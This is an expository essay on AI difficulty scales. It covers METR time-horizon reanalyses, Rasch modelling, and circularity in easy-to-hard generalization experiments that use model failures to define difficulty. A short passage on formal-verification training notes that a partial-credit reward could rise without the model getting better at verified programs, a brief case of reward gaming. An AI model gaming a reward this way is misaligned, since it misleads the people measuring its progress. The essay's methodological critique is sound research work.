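*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online in 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about METR's time horizons. It uses a Bayesian two-parameter model in which a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of human time plus a random amount for each task, and it compares four possible curves for ability over time. All four fit about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts of the time horizon at a 50% chance of success differ much more.

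| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The straight line corresponds to a doubling of the horizon every 4.3 months. A fifth curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date, was uninformative because its estimated date hardly moved from the prior. A METR researcher replied that results go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that several of the curves looked like poor fits to the older trend. The analyst then added the older results, which showed a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The data still did not distinguish between the other four curves.

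"Straight line" has a meaning here only relative to the logarithm of human time. In the reanalysis, difficulty for AI systems rises nearly linearly with that logarithm, which gives some support for treating each doubling of human time as an equal step. However, tasks scatter widely around this relation, and a sizable share are as hard for AI systems as average tasks more than 20 times as long.

This scatter affects the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. For example, three tasks of equal length might include one of average difficulty, one 3 logits easier and one 3 logits harder. A system 1.4 logits above the average task succeeds on that task 80% of the time, but averages only 65% across all three. It would need to be 2.8 logits above to average 80%. The 50% horizon is the same whether it is defined by success on the average task or by average success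 across all three, because the easier and harder tasks offset each other.

The reanalysis first claimed that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold because it had used the average task. The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to every task near a given length, so the curve already reflects much of the scatter. The analyst conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong. For what appeared to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one.

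A statistician who works with METR, and whose own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice METR's, agreed that a random task is the right definition. The results probably differ because some task lengths are researchers' estimates instead of measured times. Treating errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty makes the scatter too large and the horizon too short. The tenfold figure is therefore doubtful, though both sides accept that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

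### How the response curve moves the top system

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on modelling choices. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. Changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at the long end.

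The note reports results for curves with thicker tails, curves that never reach 100%, and methods that assume no particular shape. Reasonable alternatives lower recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 7.8 hours. If Opus 4.5's stayed at 293 minutes, the step between them would shrink from 1.3 doublings to 0.7, but Opus 4.6 would still rank higher.

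Noise in the task lengths has a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of single human times fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data usually are. METR added more noise to see how the horizons changed, then extended the trend backwards to estimate a result without noise. Four versions of the statistical model had put Opus 4.6's horizon between roughly 8 and 12 hours, and this correction lowered the range to between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. METR warns against relying on these figures because the extrapolation is very uncertain, and considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of the modelling choices.

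In the note, fits that gave every system the same slope best predicted left-out groups of tasks. This favours equal steps, because with a common slope the ratio between two systems' odds of success is the same at every task length, as in Rasch's model. But METR explains the result by saying that separate slopes are too noisy to be worth estimating, so the true slopes could still differ.

### Tests that stop working near zero

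The cancellation conditions described earlier can test for equal steps without assuming a particular response curve, but only where success rates differ measurably. The table gives the number of successes per million attempts that the Rasch model predicts for three solvers whose ability is far below the difficulty of three items.

| Solver's ability | Item at 12 | Item at 13 | Item at 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
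| 2 | 45 | 17 | 6 |
| 3 | 123 | 45 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 123 | 45 |

If each solver makes 100 attempts at each item, there is a 93% chance that none of the nine cells shows a success. Every comparison is then a tie, and the table passes the cancellation checks automatically. It would usually pass even if the true success rates broke the conditions. Distinguishing a rate of 335 successes per million attempts from a rate of 123 per million would take about 40,000 attempts per cell.

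A useful check of whether equal steps mean the same thing requires at least three systems of different ability with middling success rates on the same three items. The systems can all be AIs, so researchers could run the check on problems no human can solve once several AI systems sometimes solve them. At the very top of the scale, there may be only one system that sometimes solves the problems, which is too few for the check.

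A related problem, the Rasch paradox in practice, arises with solvers that behave almost the same way on every attempt. If a system solves one item in all of 100 runs and another in none, the items are probably at least 7 logits apart for that system, but the results set no upper limit. Running the system with more randomness might give a finite estimate, but Lewis notes that variation is informative only if it reflects ability. Failures caused by a broken tool would also spread out the success rates, but they wouldn't show how far apart the items are.

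### Shrinking gains in school scales

School testing has had the same problem for longer. Lewis reports that when testing organisations join the tests for successive grades into one scale, some methods compress the upper grades and others stretch them, and there is little evidence for choosing between them. Yearly gains often get smaller as children get older, which could mean that older children learn less each year or that each unit at the top of the scale represents more learning.

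Briggs simulated pupils whose yearly gains shrank from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4 logits, because real achievement data commonly show this pattern. An analyst could stretch the scale more toward the top so that each year's gain equaled 1 new unit. One logit would then equal 1.25 new units between the grade 3 and grade 4 averages, and 2.5 between the grade 5 and grade 6 averages. If the response curve were changed to match, all predicted answers would stay the same.

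Briggs gave every grade the same spread in logits, which he describes as no scale shrinkage. Stretching the top of the scale would make the older grades look more varied. The test answers fit both scales, but someone who expects children to differ equally at every age would prefer logits, while someone who expects them to differ more as they get older might prefer the stretched scale.

Briggs's program recovered the shrinking gains almost exactly, but it fitted the answers with the same Rasch curve that had generated them. The result is therefore not evidence that logits measure equal amounts of learning in real schools.

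## Circularity in experiments on easy-to-hard generalization

Researchers also use difficulty scales to study easy-to-hard generalization, which is whether an AI system trained on easy problems with reliable labels also improves on hard ones. This matters because people can label problems reliably when they can solve them or check the answers, but on harder problems they may not know which answers to reward. Researchers can't test easy-to-hard generalization on problems that nobody can judge, because they couldn't tell whether the training had worked. Instead, they use a stand-in, such as training on high-school questions and testing on college questions whose answers they already have.

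Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measure how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, or with no training. If a model scores 50% with no training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the easy data recover 80% of the gap between no training and hard training.

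Human measures of difficulty can't rank problems that no human can solve, which are the problems these experiments stand in for. School grades stop at university level, and human success rates on all of these problems are zero. A scale fitted to AI results has no such cap, so researchers could use it to set training and test problems a chosen distance apart at any level. But AI systems would then supply both the difficulty ratings and the test results, which would make the experiment partly circular.

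### How earlier studies defined difficulty

Hase and colleagues used six measures of difficulty based on people: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. Those models stood in for people who can't label the hardest questions. Easy training data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, but recovery fell when the training data were much easier than the test. On college science questions, it was 74% after training on 8th-grade questions and 57% after training on 3rd-grade ones.

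Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples draw out knowledge that the model already has. They warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems. They gave their models solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. A model with 34 billion parameters scored 32.2% on a test of all five levels after fine-tuning on the easy ones, and 35.4% after fine-tuning on all of them. Their main success was with reward models, which score proposed solutions. When trained only on easy problems, these could pick out better solutions to hard ones, perhaps because judging a solution is easier than producing it.

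In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) estimated difficulty from human results for contest mathematics, programming and chess puzzles, and from AI models' results for three existing benchmarks, including GSM8K's school word problems. They trained models on one band of difficulty at a time and compared them with a model trained on a random mix. The gains formed a "generalization ridge", highest where training and test difficulty matched. The ridge appeared for contest mathematics and chess as well as for GSM8K, so it does not depend on estimating difficulty from AI models' results.

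### The ten-bin experiment

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, by Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, uses AI results alone to set difficulty. The researchers argue that human judgments are coarse, hard to collect at scale, and a poor guide to difficulty for models. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each of six benchmarks to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for comparing models. Each fit used results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models.

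Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's items by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one bin at a time, tested them on the other nine, and measured how much accuracy changed from its starting level.

Gains were largest when the training and test bins were close in difficulty, and they shrank as the gap grew in either direction. At large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below its starting level. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins but helped much less with bins from the middle of the scale upwards. On ARC, a set of school science questions, almost no training bin helped with any test bin.

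The correlations with human measures were weak overall and varied between benchmarks. The table includes the strongest positive correlations and some of the negative ones. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, and MuSR contains questions about long stories.

| Benchmark | Human measure | Rank correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
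| BBH | Length of question | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Length of answer | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

Some of these correlations may be low because the items span a narrow range of human difficulty. The MATH data contain only level 5 problems, so they leave out the contrast between easy and hard levels that Sun and colleagues studied. The ARC questions cover only grades 3 to 8.

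Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization, but the studies also measure different things. If accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.5% after either easy or hard training, easy training recovers 100% of the gain from hard training, yet that gain is only half a point. Hase and colleagues' finding of no difference between easy and hard training on ARC is therefore compatible with Kordi and colleagues' finding of almost no gain from either. Kordi's models had also already been trained to follow instructions, unlike the main model in the earlier study, so a small set of examples may have had less remaining ability to elicit.

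Newer work suggests the training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measured difficulty by the number of steps in a plan. Training on short plans helped with longer ones under every method except plain fine-tuning, which is the only method Kordi and colleagues used.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 44.6% on numerical MATH problems after training on the easier GSM8K, and about 39% after training on MATH itself. A model a third that size did better after training on MATH than on GSM8K. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained on only very easy or very hard mathematics generally did worse than models trained on a varied mix.

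### Hard because models fail

Using AI results to set difficulty creates four problems. The most basic is that the scale rates an item as hard because models failed it, so low accuracy in the hardest bin is partly a result of how the scale was made. The same problem has come up in tests built from a model's failures. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such tests may not be valid measures of ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that they are disproportionately hard for the model used to build them.

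Kordi's main results are changes in accuracy, which avoids part of the problem. But even if training raises a model's ability by exactly 1 logit on every item, its accuracy changes by different amounts at different points on the scale.

| Ability minus difficulty before training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
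| −2 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| −4 | 2% | 5% | 3 |

A trained model's gains in score would shrink from middling items to the hardest, even if training helped equally on all of them in logits. It is safer to train models on different difficulty bins and compare them on the same test bin. The ridge that Ding and colleagues found is harder to attribute to this effect, because they subtracted the score of a model trained on mixed difficulties.

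The recovery measure can also be sensitive to small errors in scores on very hard items. If a model scores 10% untrained, 11% after easy training and 12% after hard training, the easy data recover half the gap. An error of one percentage point in the 11% score would change that to none or all of the gap.

Model failures may also have affected the training data. Kordi and colleagues found that training on MATH's own solutions made every model worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen and Llama models. Problems that the sampled model never solved presumably kept their original solutions, and most of them would be in the hardest bins. Poor results after training on those bins could then come from the original solutions as well as from the problems' difficulty.

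### Wrong labels in the hardest bin

Items with wrong answer keys look hard, so they tend to collect in the hardest bin. Suppose 2% of the labels in a 1,000-item benchmark are wrong. If all 20 mislabeled items land in the hardest tenth, they make up 20% of that bin.

If a fifth of the labels in the hardest bin are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores only 80% there. If training raises a model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items from 40% to 60%, its measured accuracy rises only from 32% to 48%. A model trained on that bin also learns from the wrong labels. When Hase and colleagues added labelling errors to their data, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Labelling errors alone could therefore make hard training data appear less useful.

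Kordi and colleagues checked samples from their hardest bins and found no sign of systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five wrong labels in the hardest bin, just under 4%, which is too few to explain its difficulty. But one of their examples from ARC looks suspicious. It is a 3rd-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, yet it is in the hardest bin, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both got it wrong. A faulty answer key or a quirk of the scoring could explain this just as well as real difficulty.

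An analyst can sometimes tell a wrong label from a hard item by checking which models fail. Stronger models should match the answer key more often than weaker ones if the key is right, and less often if it is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fits both patterns to each item and compares how well they explain the results of 114 models. Of the 200 items the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels according to the reference judgments.

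GPT-5.4 made those reference judgments by combining the opinions of several strong models, so the judgments could share mistakes with the models being tested. The method also needs some models strong enough to find the right answer. If none of them can solve an item, there may be no trend to detect, and if the strongest models share a misconception, a correct label will look wrong.

Extra parameters for faulty items, such as the feasibility parameter described earlier, can also distort the difficulty scale. When Kordi and colleagues tried an item response model with a similar limit on each item's success rate, it placed items that no model had solved near the middle of the scale. This is one reason they chose the Rasch model, which keeps unsolved items at the top but also puts faulty ones there.

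### Drift after selection

Some items are labeled hard only because a model happened to fail them when researchers measured their difficulty. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems and attempts each once. The researchers label the roughly 50 it fails "hard" and the rest "easy". If the model tries them all again without any training, it should solve about half of each set, so accuracy rises from 0% to about 50% on the "hard" set and falls from 100% to about 50% on the "easy" set. Researchers could mistake this regression to the mean for easy-to-hard generalization combined with forgetting.

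*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) classed problems as "easy" if three Claude models had all answered them correctly. When the smallest of the three tried these problems again, it failed 59% of those from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 83% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

The drift can persist even after many attempts. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 128 attempts at each of a set of AIME problems and found 25 that it never solved. They then retested the same model without training it, and it solved seven of those 25. Across 110 such comparisons, an average of about 18% of the unsolved problems appeared newly solved.

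Researchers can correct for this by choosing items with one set of attempts and measuring them with another. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) applied this to cases where an AI agent had a high success rate before receiving extra instructions. The instructions seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points in the attempts used to select the cases, but by only 0.5 points in fresh attempts. Xu and colleagues recommend running an untrained copy of the model through the whole experiment and using its apparent improvement to estimate the drift.

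This problem is small for Kordi's bins, because each item's difficulty is estimated from thousands of models. When the researchers refitted the difficulties with a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the models, the rank correlation with the original difficulties was at least 0.998. The problem would be much larger in a study that selected hard items from a few attempts by the model it was about to train.

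### Shared training data

Even thousands of models give correlated evidence about which problems are hard, because many start from the same base model and most learn from similar text on the web. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both have high accuracy. A Google model and a Writer model, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

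A question that appears in the training data of most models will look easy whether or not it requires much skill. A new model trained on the same data will also do well on it. The difficulty scale would then predict the new model's results partly because it reflects which questions were in the training data. Hase et al. and Kordi et al. both acknowledge that they could not rule out such exposure.

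The refits on random subsets don't address this problem, because a random quarter of the models has much the same mix of families and training data as the whole. A better check would be to leave out every model from one developer, or every model built on one base model, and see whether the order of difficulty stays the same.

### Prediction instead of definition

The charge of circularity would be much stronger if the model being tested had supplied all the difficulties. When other models supply them, accuracy might not fall from the easier bins to the harder ones, because different solvers can find different problems hard. Earlier studies, for example, found that difficulties from small neural networks agreed only weakly with difficulties from people. Kordi and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models that were not in the calibration population and found that accuracy did fall consistently from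 the easier bins to the harder ones.

This defence works for claims about similar AI systems. The scale has predictive value if a developer can use it to identify questions the next model will probably fail, whatever the reason. But Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen 2.5 and was probably trained on much of the same public text, so the check can't show that the bins would predict results for a very different kind of solver.

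How the bins were made also doesn't fully explain the training results. In the Rasch model, training can change only a solver's ability, which shifts the log-odds of a correct answer equally on every item, so it can't raise accuracy in one bin while lowering it in another. If the losses at large gaps are not just noise, they show that training changed the relative difficulty of the items for that model. This supports the view that difficulty depends on the population of solvers, since the same model before and after training can behave like two different populations.

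However, the cause may be task type rather than difficulty. BBH contains many kinds of task, and items of one kind may fall into neighbouring bins. Training on simple logic expressions might help with nearby bins because those bins contain more logic expressions. Researchers could check this by comparing easy and hard items within a single task.

### Who marks the answers above the ceiling?

All of these experiments use questions with known answers. For problems no human can solve, researchers can use a difficulty scale only if they have a reliable way to mark the answers in the response matrix. The strongest option is a formal proof check, as in Epoch AI's test on Erdős's conjectures, because the marks then don't depend on any model's opinion.

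Researchers still have to decide what counts as a success. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs with proofs that a verifier could check. The training reward gave partial credit for programs that could be built but not verified, so the average reward could rise without the model getting better at producing verified programs. A response matrix should record a 1 only when the whole program passes.

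Other problems have answers that are easy to check without a proof. *RLVE* (2025) describes problem generators that each come with a checking program. For Sudoku, the program checks the answer against the rules, without a stored solution. This method works however strong the solver is, but it excludes most questions in science, policy and mathematics written in ordinary prose.

For questions without known answers, researchers may turn to AI judges. *UQ* (2025) collected questions that people had not answered and used AI validators to rule out false answers, leaving people to review the rest. It measured the validators' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, which has an answer key. Using them on unsolved questions therefore assumes that their accuracy carries over, which is a form of easy-to-hard generalization. Using a reward model trained on easy problems to judge unsolved ones requires the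 same assumption. Sun and colleagues could confirm that theirs worked on hard problems because they had the answers.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods of getting a model to tell true statements from false ones, including a simple classifier trained only on comparisons between numbers. In one test, they added a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. In another, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer and checked whether the methods became less confident on the opinions. No method did reliably well across their tests. They could detect the failures only because they had the true labels, which they would not have for problems no human can solve.

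### When models supply the key and the difficulty

A method that takes less effort is to ask many models and treat their most common answer as correct. The same votes then determine both the answer key and the difficulty. The table shows three invented items attempted by 15 models.

| Item | How the models answer | Success rate with the true key | Success rate with the majority key |
|---|---|---|---|
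| A | 14 right, 1 wrong | 93% | 93% |
| B | 3 right, 12 give the same wrong answer | 20% | 80% |
| C | None right, 9 give the same wrong answer | 0% | 60% |

No model can solve item C, but most appear to solve it when the majority answer is used as the key. If an answer needs more than half the votes to become the key, every item will have a success rate above 50%. The scale then measures disagreement among models instead of difficulty, and items on which all the models give the same wrong answer look easy.

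Such shared mistakes are common in at least some fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the vote had been the answer key, that model's correct answers would have been marked wrong on at least 6% of the questions. A majority key therefore penalises the strongest systems, whose results matter most at the top of the scale.

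Using models from different developers may not solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four were wrong on six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but the results give some reason not to treat agreement between different developers' models as proof that an answer is correct.

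### Designs that reduce the circularity

Researchers can estimate difficulty with one population of models and test models from another. The two populations should differ in developer, base model and, as far as possible, training data. If gains shrink as the difficulty gap grows, whichever population is used to set the difficulty bins, the result is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one population. Using separate populations does not correct wrong labels, since both would fail the same mislabelled items.

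Researchers can also fix the difficulties before the tested models exist. The order of the items then can't depend on the new models' results, and publishing it in advance would stop researchers from adjusting the bins afterwards. New models may still have seen the questions, so the items should stay private. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) used a version of this design. It selected a hard set of engineering problems using a formula based on features such as whether a common shortcut fails, and froze the set before running any model. For another set, it kept the types of problem that Claude Sonnet 5 often failed, so the circularity returns for that model and perhaps for related models.

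The most direct remedy is a second measure of difficulty that does not depend on solvers' results. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) built deductive reasoning problems at set levels of difficulty and found that models were generally less accurate at higher levels. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) measured difficulty by the number of turns used to scramble a Rubik's Cube. A model trained on cubes scrambled with up to three turns could also solve some scrambled with four or five, and a program can check whether a cube is solved.

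Difficulty predicted from a question's text can still depend on solvers' results. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, predicts difficulty by training a model to imitate students' answers. Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty without solving it avoids this dependence, but in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) such ratings identified only the very hardest economics problems and otherwise barely tracked the models' success.

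Researchers could combine these designs by generating problems at known levels, fitting a Rasch scale to one group of models, and training a different group on the easy levels. If gains shrank with distance from the training levels on both scales, the result would not depend on using AI failures to define difficulty. But this is possible only for problems that a program can generate and check, and the results may not apply well to problems that need a new idea.
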